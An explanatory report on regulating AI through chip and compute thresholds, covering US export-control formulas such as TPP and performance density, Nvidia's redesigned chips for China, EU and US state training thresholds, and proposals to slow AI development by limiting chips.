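# Regulating AI through chip efficiency thresholds, and how international coordination changes the cost of acting alone

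## What chip thresholds are and why AI regulation might use them

A chip threshold is a legal limit or trigger based on the properties of a single computer chip. The property may be the chip's total speed or its efficiency, meaning how much computing it does per square millimetre of area, per watt or per dollar. Since October 2022 the United States has used such thresholds to decide which chips companies need a government licence to sell to China. A smaller body of writing, much of it by bloggers and independent researchers, proposes using thresholds to limit which chips anyone may make or run, so that artificial intelligence develops more slowly everywhere, including in the country that adopts the limit, though no government has yet adopted one.

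### Computing power and AI capability

An AI chip is a processor that does the many parallel multiplications needed to train and run AI models. A laptop's central processor works through varied instructions a few at a time, while an AI chip such as the H100, from the American company Nvidia, has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once. Engineers call this SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). It suits AI because a language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying other numbers by them and adding up the results.

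A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the FLOP spent on a task to the distance a car travels, and FLOP/s to the car's speed. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large models take 10^25 FLOP or more to train. A single H100 would need over 300 years to do that, so developers link thousands of chips.

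During training, a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts every parameter to reduce it. For each fragment, the prediction takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter and the correction about four, so a common rule of thumb is that total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × text fragments. Training a larger model, or training on more text, therefore requires more FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion fragments of training text, required about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by this estimate.

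Researchers have found that a model's error falls smoothly as parameters, data and computing grow together, a pattern they call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model whose smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a regulator who knows the training FLOP can roughly estimate a model's capability before training begins. This relation is only a tendency, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing, and developers can also improve answers by using more computing when the model runs.

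### Chip, cluster and training run

A law can draw its line at the chip, at a group of linked chips, or at the training of a single model.

The US export category 3A090.a is a chip threshold. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), it covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, along with some slower ones. TPP is the speed measure used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It is calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers being processed. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, more than three times the threshold.

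A cluster threshold depends on the combined computing power of linked chips. One has applied in US law since 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China. The capacity of data centres that share work is counted together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. Because the rule concerns how chips are used, chips already installed can come under it later if the operator changes whom it serves.

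Training thresholds count the total FLOP used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by restricting a model's access to the market or fining its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

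France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to spare their own firms, and the Commission can change it without new legislation, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, which calls it an outdated figure from 2023. The threshold was still 10^25 when Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* compared it with the newer American laws.

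Those laws, in California, New York and Illinois, all use 10^26, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 falls above the European line and below the American one. All three states place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and in Illinois large developers must also pay for yearly independent audits. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027 (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The Illinois act takes effect the same day as New York's, though many of its duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

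Congress may still override these state laws. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). By the end of November, one of its two sponsors was reworking their FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

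A developer that crosses one of these training thresholds must handle paperwork, tests and audits, but crossing it does not by itself bar the developer from training. The export thresholds are stricter because selling chips above them without a licence is illegal.

A cluster with 12 million TPP performs 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At full capacity, it would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about five months and the American states' threshold of 10^26 in a little over four years. Real training runs take longer because no developer keeps every chip busy all the time. A developer with slower chips can still reach either total by linking more of them or running them longer, so a chip threshold alone doesn't rule out a large model, but it does raise the cost of hardware and electricity.

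### The supply chain

Outside China, the supply of AI chips depends on a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and two other American companies, AMD and Google, design much of the rest. All three use TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data fast enough to keep their arithmetic units busy. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC prints its finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells.

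In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern attributes the concentration of chip manufacturing to the price of factories and to economies of scale. According to figures from 2012, 20 manufacturers could make chips with 130-nanometre features, by then an old technology, but only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres. In 2017 the head of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries put the cost of a factory for 5-nanometre chips at $14 billion to $18 billion. Gwern adds that scattering production among small factories to escape regulation would serve the regulator's aim anyway, because it would make chips more expensive and slow progress.

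Chips appeal to regulators because they are physical objects made in a few very large factories whose owners have a lot to lose. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them and officials cannot count the copies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats AI's dependence on one supply chain as a significant source of leverage, while warning that many forms of international restraint would also concentrate power. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has already used this leverage beyond chips themselves, imposing controls on some high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. But no single government has all of the companies in this supply chain on its territory.

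### Denial and general restraint

Every export threshold described so far is meant to limit the computing power available to China and certain other countries, without limiting how much US companies can buy. The November 2026 rule makes this difference in treatment explicit. It requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but The Vanguard USA reports that it exempts chips for US-headquartered companies that meet its reporting requirements.

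General restraint aims to slow everyone, including the country that makes the rules. If an export control sets Chinese developers back by two years while American developers speed up, it has worked as a denial policy but has probably not given the world more time before more dangerous systems arrive. A domestic ceiling that rivals ignore has the opposite problem, since it slows the country that adopted it and narrows that country's lead.

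Export controls also change with trade and diplomacy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming denial, as they had before. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Experience with these controls is good evidence on whether officials can define a fast chip and track where it goes, but much weaker evidence on whether a government would hold its own companies to a ceiling, because none of the controls included such a ceiling.

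### Early proposals for slowing everyone

The idea of influencing AI development by regulating chip factories predates the current AI boom. Gwern considered worldwide regulation of these factories as a way to delay the emulation of human brains on computers, and conceded that more expensive processing power would slow economic growth and cause deaths among the poor.

*Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window* (2023), a February post on the forum LessWrong, directly called for limits on AI chips. (The Overton window is the range of policies that people regard as open to discussion.) The post mainly compares these chips to enriched uranium. Research took less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget, and a capable student can follow the physics of a simple bomb. The industrial effort of producing fissile material is too great for most states, so non-proliferation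 policy concentrates there. Similarly, the design of a GPT model "fits on a napkin", and a regulator who persuaded 99 per cent of AI researchers would still face the remaining 1 per cent. But fast parallel chips need a supply chain of hundreds of thousands of people, and governments can seize its assets. The post predicts little harm outside video games, cryptocurrency mining and AI, because ordinary processors could keep improving.

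The comparison with nuclear weapons is persuasive about where the bottleneck lies but less so about politics. The five recognised nuclear powers gained from a rule that kept the bomb from others, whereas every country that signs a ban on faster chips gives up something it wants. The ban also would not affect chips already sold, which developers could keep linking together in larger numbers.

Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, also proposed a limit on the chip itself, but mainly because of energy use rather than to slow AI. He would cap how densely manufacturers pack transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, though he named no figure for the cap. He argued that tightly packed transistors produce heat that cannot disperse, so the industry builds ever more elaborate cooling and governments plan new power supplies to match. He preferred "computational sufficiency",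 meaning only as much computing as a society's problems require. However, Burns grants that denser packing has also reduced the electricity each computation uses, so a density cap could raise total energy use if demand for computing stayed the same.

Other proposals leave the chip alone and limit what developers do with it. One takes its form from the 2°C climate target and would hold the growth of training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the permitted growth is 10^0.2, or about 58 per cent a year, a doubling every 18 months. Between 2010 and May 2024 the computing behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. The proposal expresses the ceiling for year *Y* as

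log₁₀(training FLOP) < 24 + 0.2 × (*Y* − 2022).

For 2026 this gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU's reporting threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would not have been allowed until 2029. Taken literally, the target would halt frontier development for several years and then allow slow growth. Critics saw that companies and countries that had not yet built a model like GPT-4 would be hard to persuade. They also worried about an overhang, in which unused computing power and better methods build up while the limit holds and anyone who breaks it can exploit them at once.

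The blogger felipecalerof is also mainly concerned with overhang, and offers the most detailed plan of the group in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* felipecalerof argues that a six-month pause would mostly delay progress until the seventh month, and instead proposes a yearly cap on all the computing that each AI company uses for research and development. Companies that came near the cap would pay a progressive tax, and a separate cap on single training runs would serve as a backstop. The plan targets research as a whole because final training runs use only about a tenth of research computing, by an estimate from one laboratory in one year, and the rest produces most of the better algorithms. The cap is meant for harms that might arrive suddenly, and the tax for those that grow gradually. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it can manage the added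 risk.

The plan's author admits that it has gaps. A company might relabel research as ordinary customer use or split itself in two, and a cap on each company holds back the leaders while followers catch up. Critics have also scorned taxes on computing, notably Albrecht (2026) in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, though he quotes the economist Anton Korinek as saying the idea had become much more mainstream within three months.

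felipecalerof and the uranium post disagree outright about limiting chip factories. The blogger leaves such limits out of the plan because the collateral damage would be "overwhelming". How much damage there would be depends largely on what one counts. A ban on faster AI chips would spare most laptops but hold back harmless AI, since the same chips run a model that predicts protein shapes and one that might help build a weapon.

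Asked why the United States should slow down if China will not, felipecalerof answers that politics may shift enough to allow an international agreement, or that the American lead may grow large enough for the country to give some of it up. Neither condition holds yet. Any chip threshold meant to slow AI development in general therefore raises two questions. The first is whether developers would end up with less capable AI than they would otherwise have built, even after they and chipmakers adapt to the limit. The second is whether a limit that works in the country that adopts it would still help if other countries did not follow.

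## How a threshold measures a chip, and how chipmakers design around it

Whether a chip limit slows anyone depends partly on what it measures. A chipmaker can redesign a product to score low on the measured property while keeping the qualities that the law doesn't cover. Nvidia has done this twice in response to US export rules, first with the A800 and H800 and then with the H20. Those rules were meant to deny chips to foreign buyers, so Nvidia could keep selling its best chips at home. A government that wanted to slow its own industry would still need a legal definition of a fast chip, and would face much the same problem.

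### Speed and density

The current formula for total processing performance (TPP) dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that the chip could do each second at its theoretical peak. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Speeds on data sheets already include that factor, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the number of bits. If a chip has several processing units, one adds up their results.

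Lockwood's technical notes list the H100's speed as 989.4 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. When TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

The export rules count only dense arithmetic. The H100 can also skip some multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern, which doubles its nominal speed. Nvidia's data sheet lists this doubled "sparse" figure, 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, with an asterisk. Multiplying it by 16 gives twice the legal value. Mistaking the dense figure, 989 trillion, for the sparse one and halving it before multiplying gives about 7,900, half the legal value.

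Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The H100's die, which the later H200 shares, has an area of 814 mm² according to EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, so the H100's density is about 19.4. Only logic dies with "non-planar" transistors count towards the area. These transistors, used in all recent advanced manufacturing, stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. A chipmaker therefore can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap, older silicon with flat transistors to the package.

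### October 2022: the A800 and H800

The original control, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), had no density test. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the same limit of 4,800 on a similar measure of speed and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to memory. The data-exchange condition made sense because chips that train a large model together must constantly swap results, and slow links leave them idle.

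The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a maker could escape it by failing one. Nvidia lowered the transfer rates of the A100 and H100, left their arithmetic nearly intact, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. The rule covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a reversible software setting would not have been enough. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) reported shipments in the hundreds of thousands and judged performance in actual AI work to be nearly identical. They describe the reduction as slight, but the H100's main link runs at 900 gigabytes a second, and the H800 had to give up at least a third of that. If they are right about performance, the interconnect limit was too high to slow the chips much in AI work.

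### October 2023: adding density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. But a limit on speed alone would have left a gap. If an H100 were divided into four small chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, while the four together could do the same arithmetic as the original. Each small chip would still have a density of 19.4, and officials added the density test to catch this kind of workaround.

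The resulting lines sort data-centre chips into a small number of groups.

| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3A090.b |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | under 1.6 | outside 3A090 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | under 3.2 | outside 3A090 |
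| under 1,600 | any | outside 3A090 |

Data-centre chips in 3A090.a needed a licence. For those in 3A090.b, the rule created an exception that let a company export to China if it notified officials first and they raised no objection within 25 days.

A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 and an area of 811 mm², almost that of the H100, has a density of 5.92. The density threshold of 5.92 therefore holds small chips to roughly the same standard that the TPP threshold of 4,800 sets for the largest ones. The density threshold doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. At the H100's density, a chip just under that limit would have a die of about 82 mm². Ten of these chips would match an H100's TPP, but the buyer would have to link ten times as many chips and supply each with memory.

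A density test also restricts chips that are efficient but not powerful. Patel and colleagues were surprised to find that it blocked Nvidia's L4, a modest data-centre chip that they thought even advocates of strict controls did not want controlled.

### The H20

In the same article, published on 24 October 2023, Patel and colleagues concluded that Nvidia could not get around the new rules even with a completely new design. Sixteen days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described three new Nvidia chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, that got around the rules (*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*).

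The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its TPP is 2,368 at either precision. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its performance density as 2.9, which matches 2,368 divided by the 814 mm² area of the H100 die.

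The chip's TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 keep it outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Both figures are less than half the 3A090.a thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92. 3A090.b would have covered the chip if its TPP had been 32 points higher, at 2,400, because its density is above 1.6. It would also have covered the chip at a density of 3.2, because its TPP is above 1,600. Nvidia therefore did not even need to give the 25-day notice.

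The rule counts the whole area of an advanced die, however little arithmetic its circuits can do. Patel and colleagues overlooked this when they argued that blank silicon would not help because the rule accounts for it. The rule excludes only older kinds of silicon. Nvidia could therefore offer a full-sized H100 die at about 15 per cent of its rated speed and still have its density calculated over the full area. This wastes silicon, so the rule imposed a cost even on the chip that escaped it. A design with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 mm² of advanced silicon to keep its density below 3.2.

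Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance, but the chip has more memory than the H100, and its memory is faster. The H200, a 2024 upgrade of the H100, has even more memory than the H20, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 15,800 | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
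| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, and it matters most when a finished model is answering questions. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. To produce one fragment of text for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes but do only about 140 billion operations. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to do the reading and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. The H100 does the arithmetic even faster but takes 21 milliseconds to do the reading, so the H20 is faster at this task despite its reduced computing power.

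The H20 loses its advantage when serving many users at once, because one pass through memory can serve them all, while the arithmetic grows with each user. In this simplified example, which ignores the extra memory each conversation takes up, the H100 becomes faster once a batch exceeds about 44 users. Training also processes many text fragments together, so the H100's advantage there approaches the full 6.7 to 1 ratio in arithmetic speed.

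Published comparisons fit this pattern. Patel and colleagues found that one of the new chips ran language models more than 20 per cent faster than the H100, close to its 19 per cent advantage in memory bandwidth. Wccftech reported that the H20 was 28 per cent behind the top H100 configuration in a single synthetic test, although it is 85 per cent behind by TPP. The October 2023 rule restricted training models far more than using them, and a domestic ceiling that copied its formula would do the same.

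The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the H20 needed an export licence after all, and that officials had approved only limited quantities. By then, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

### January 2026: a line drawn around the H200

Nvidia had been designing chips to fit the rules, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule around existing chips, naming the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to the legal news service JD Supra, President Trump had announced on 8 December that both chips could be exported to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government.

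The rule gives case-by-case review to exports of chips with both a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. These exports still need a licence. The H200 easily meets both conditions. Its performance density is more than three times the highest 2023 threshold, but the new rule does not consider performance density.

The H20's design had exploited memory. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had already added high-bandwidth memory to the control list as a separate product. The 2026 rule measures a chip's actual memory bandwidth, including memory both inside and outside the chip's package. The total must include any path to memory that the maker does not count as a link to other chips, so bandwidth still counts if the data is rerouted through such a path.

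The rule also limits quantity, so the combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the combined TPP of the same product that the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule's summary restricts the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The operative text does not repeat that restriction, but the cap has nearly the same effect, because a chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero.

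The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and must describe how the Chinese buyer will keep out military users. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, whereas the earlier rules took a chip's speed from the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. Only direct exports from the United States qualify. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that re-exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial. It also reports that a presidential proclamation of 14 January set a 25 per cent import duty on chips with "similar, but not identical" performance parameters, so makers must now check two official definitions.

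The administration defended the policy largely on commercial grounds. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, quotes Trump as saying the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that the rules should evolve with technology and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the cap and certifications as a way to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's.

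McGuire, of the American research institute the Council on Foreign Relations, called the rule incoherent in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. He argued that applying its conditions faithfully would probably block most exports, because high-bandwidth memory is so scarce that production for China is likely to reduce the supply for American customers. He also argued that the conditions would protect nothing if officials applied them loosely, because the Commerce Department could rarely prove that a company had knowingly made a false certification.

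McGuire took an estimate of two million H200s sold in the United States and inferred a cap of about one million for China. He calculated that one million H200s would raise the AI computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 per cent, compared with relying on domestic chips alone. He also wrote that the rule allows chips 13 times more powerful than before. That figure matches the new ceiling of 21,000 divided by 1,600, the lowest of the 2023 thresholds, but chips could already legally exceed 1,600 by a wide margin, as the H20 did. The new ceiling is about nine times the H20's performance, and the H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20.

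His summary also joins the speed and memory conditions with "or", but the rule uses "and". Under his wording, a chip of any speed could qualify if its memory were slow enough. This error doesn't affect his objection to the certifications, which is the harder of his objections for the administration to answer.

### Computing per watt and per dollar

None of these rules limits how much computing a chip does per watt or per dollar, the kinds of efficiency developers pay for.

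A limit on performance per watt would cap how much computing a developer gets from a given supply of electricity. If a government capped efficiency at half the H100's, a data centre with a fixed power connection could do at most half the arithmetic it could do with H100s, however many chips its owner bought. Limits on TPP or density don't have this effect, because a developer can make up for slower chips by plugging in more of them.

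A chip has no single efficiency. Nvidia's data sheet lists one version of the H100 that draws up to 700 watts and another that draws up to 400. At full power, the 700-watt version does about 1.4 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second per watt, and the 400-watt version does about 2.1 trillion. The 700-watt version is faster in total but a third less efficient. A chipmaker could therefore comply with a ceiling on efficiency by running its chips at higher power, and the law would then slow progress by wasting electricity. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to report power consumption at maximum TPP, which at least standardizes the setting, but no limit depends on the reported figure.

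Computing per dollar is the measure closest to what a developer with a budget cares about. The Institute for Progress argues that it matters more than the speed of any single chip, since buyers can link chips until they have enough computing. It estimates that the H200 offers about 70 per cent as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the B300, Nvidia's flagship at the time, and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A limit on speed per chip can therefore separate two chips widely even when they offer buyers fairly similar value for money.

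But sellers set prices, so a company could meet a per-dollar ceiling by charging more, which would slow its customers and raise its profits. Performance per dollar also depends heavily on the task. Nvidia marketed its newer Blackwell chips as 30 times better than the H200 at running models. After adjusting for price and for assumptions that favoured Blackwell, the Institute for Progress found near parity on many tasks and at most a fivefold advantage. A regulator would have to choose a task, and chipmakers would then tune their chips to it.

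### Number formats, packages and unusual chips

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations, so that a maker gains nothing by quoting the speed for numbers with fewer bits. This works on the H100, where halving the bits doubles the speed and leaves TPP unchanged. It works less well on newer chips such as the B300, which does three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8. Its TPP is therefore 50 per cent higher at 4 bits, and the higher figure is the one that counts legally. Yet the Institute for Progress found in late 2025 that most training probably did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic. It also notes that an H200 can store a model in 4-bit numbers and calculate in 8-bit ones, which reduces the load on its memory without changing its TPP.

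Chips often multiply short numbers and add up the results in longer ones, so which length to count is open to argument. The 2022 rule used the length of the longest input or output, while the 2023 rule uses only the length of the numbers being multiplied. Patel and colleagues worried about Nvidia's RTX 4080, a gaming card that, by their count, multiplies 8-bit numbers 320 trillion times a second and adds them up at 16 bits. Its TPP is 5,120 if counted at 16 bits, which is over the limit, but 2,560 if counted at 8 bits, as the 2023 text appears to require.

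Packaging creates a different problem because makers increasingly put several dies in one package, where they work almost as a single chip. Four dies with a TPP of 3,000 each count as four moderate chips if sold separately, but as one very fast chip if the law treats the package as a unit. Density is the same either way, which is a major advantage of using it as a measure. Measured interconnect bandwidth does depend on packaging, because the January 2026 definition leaves out traffic between chips in the same package. Moving a link inside the package therefore removes it from the count.

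Some chips are hard to measure with any formula. One company complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security that a field-programmable logic device has no inherent calculating speed to report, because the buyer configures its circuits after purchase. Analogue chips, which represent numbers as varying signal levels, had their own clause in the 2022 export controls. The simpler 2023 entry refers to "digital processing units", so a purely analogue chip seems to fall outside it. This matters little for exports today, because Patel and colleagues saw no promise yet in analogue designs for current kinds of AI model. But a worldwide ceiling on digital chips would give every designer a reason to try analogue designs.

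### How ordinary processors get caught

The 2022 interconnect condition separated data-centre chips from most others, since a gaming card has little need to exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. When officials dropped it, they needed another way to leave ordinary products alone, so they based the exemption on the chip's intended market. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. Above that, the maker can use the notification procedure. Patel and colleagues counted the RTX 4090, a gaming card, among the products that would need permission, and expected officials to grant it.

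A server's central processor has no such exemption, even if it mostly handles databases and web pages. The entry covers integrated circuits with digital processing units, whatever their main use. Makers of server processors have been adding matrix-multiplication units because customers want to run AI models on them. A processor with 64 cores, each doing 1.6 trillion 16-bit operations a second, would have a TPP of about 1,640 and would come under control if its density reached 3.2. The LessWrong post that proposed banning faster SIMD chips assumed that ordinary processors could keep improving, but a definition based on multiplication speed would stop some of them from doing so.

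Regulators have faced this problem before with whole computers. In 2006 the Commerce Department adopted a new measure of their performance, adjusted peak performance, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). By the time companies commented on the 2022 chip rule, the limit under that measure was 29 units and was about to rise to 70. Officials can raise an export limit as ordinary machines improve because its purpose is to preserve a lead over a rival. A ceiling meant to slow everyone would lose its effect if it rose at the same pace, but if it stayed fixed, it would cover more of the ordinary market with each new generation of gaming cards and server processors.

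## How much a limit on chips slows AI development

A developer that can't buy the fastest chips can buy more of the slower ones, train for longer, or find software that needs less computing. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much the extra chips would cost and how much delay the longer training would cause. The effect of better software is harder to estimate, and it matters more over several years.

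### More chips and more electricity

The number of chips that a training run needs is

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer gets in practice. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 14 times what Llama 3.1 required, in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, and one H20, the slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs about 5.1 × 10^20.

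| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 989 | 148 |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | about 146,000 | about 978,000 |
| Maximum power per chip (H20 figure assumed) | 700 W | 400 W |
| Power for the chips alone | about 102 MW | about 391 MW |
| Days needed with 146,000 chips | 100 | about 670 |

The developer with H20s needs 6.7 times as many chips and nearly four times as much electricity, not counting cooling and network equipment. It would probably need even more of both, because a bigger cluster spends more of its time passing results between chips. If utilisation fell to 30 per cent, the run would need 1.3 million H20s. The developer could instead accept a 670-day run, but the finished model would compete with others almost two years newer.

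Using slower chips raises costs by less than the number of extra chips suggests, because each chip costs less. Press reports described a planned Nvidia chip for China, the B30A, with one processor die and four stacks of memory, half as many of each as the flagship B300. It would have had half the B300's performance at about half the price. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for Progress, estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth. The B30A's specifications were speculative, but the reasoning applies to any chip that a maker simply cuts in half. The chips cost the same in total, and the buyer pays extra mainly for connecting more of them.

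Huawei already makes up for slower chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, each much slower than Nvidia's best. According to Adamson and colleagues, Nvidia's top Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much computing per watt as CloudMatrix. Huawei's bigger constraint is that it can't make enough chips. Adamson and colleagues put the capacity of the United States and its partners to manufacture advanced processor dies at 35 to 38 times China's in 2025, after adjusting for quality.

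A limit on quantity caps a developer's total computing power, while a limit on the speed of each chip does not, unless something also limits how many chips the developer can get. The November 2026 export rule sets a quantity limit of 12 million TPP. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about 53 years to complete the hypothetical run.

### What a fixed limit costs as chips improve

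A limit that stays fixed becomes more expensive every year, because developers lose the better chips they would otherwise have bought. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured how quickly those chips have been arriving. The team, based at MIT, collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre chips, from the first generation of the mid-2000s to the B300 of 2025. They fitted each property to an exponential curve,

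Y = αe^(βt)

where *t* is the year and β sets the growth rate. The doubling time is then ln 2 ÷ β.

| Property | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.0 years |
| Rated power | 4.6% | about 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 40.8% | about 2 years |

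Speed per watt grew faster than speed per dollar because Nvidia's prices rose faster than its chips' power consumption. Among the fastest chips of each year, 16-bit speed per watt rose by 55.4 per cent a year. If these trends continued, a government that froze chip speed for five years would leave its developers with chips about 11 times slower than they could otherwise have had. If it froze speed per dollar for five years instead, developers would get about a fifth as much computing per dollar as they otherwise would.

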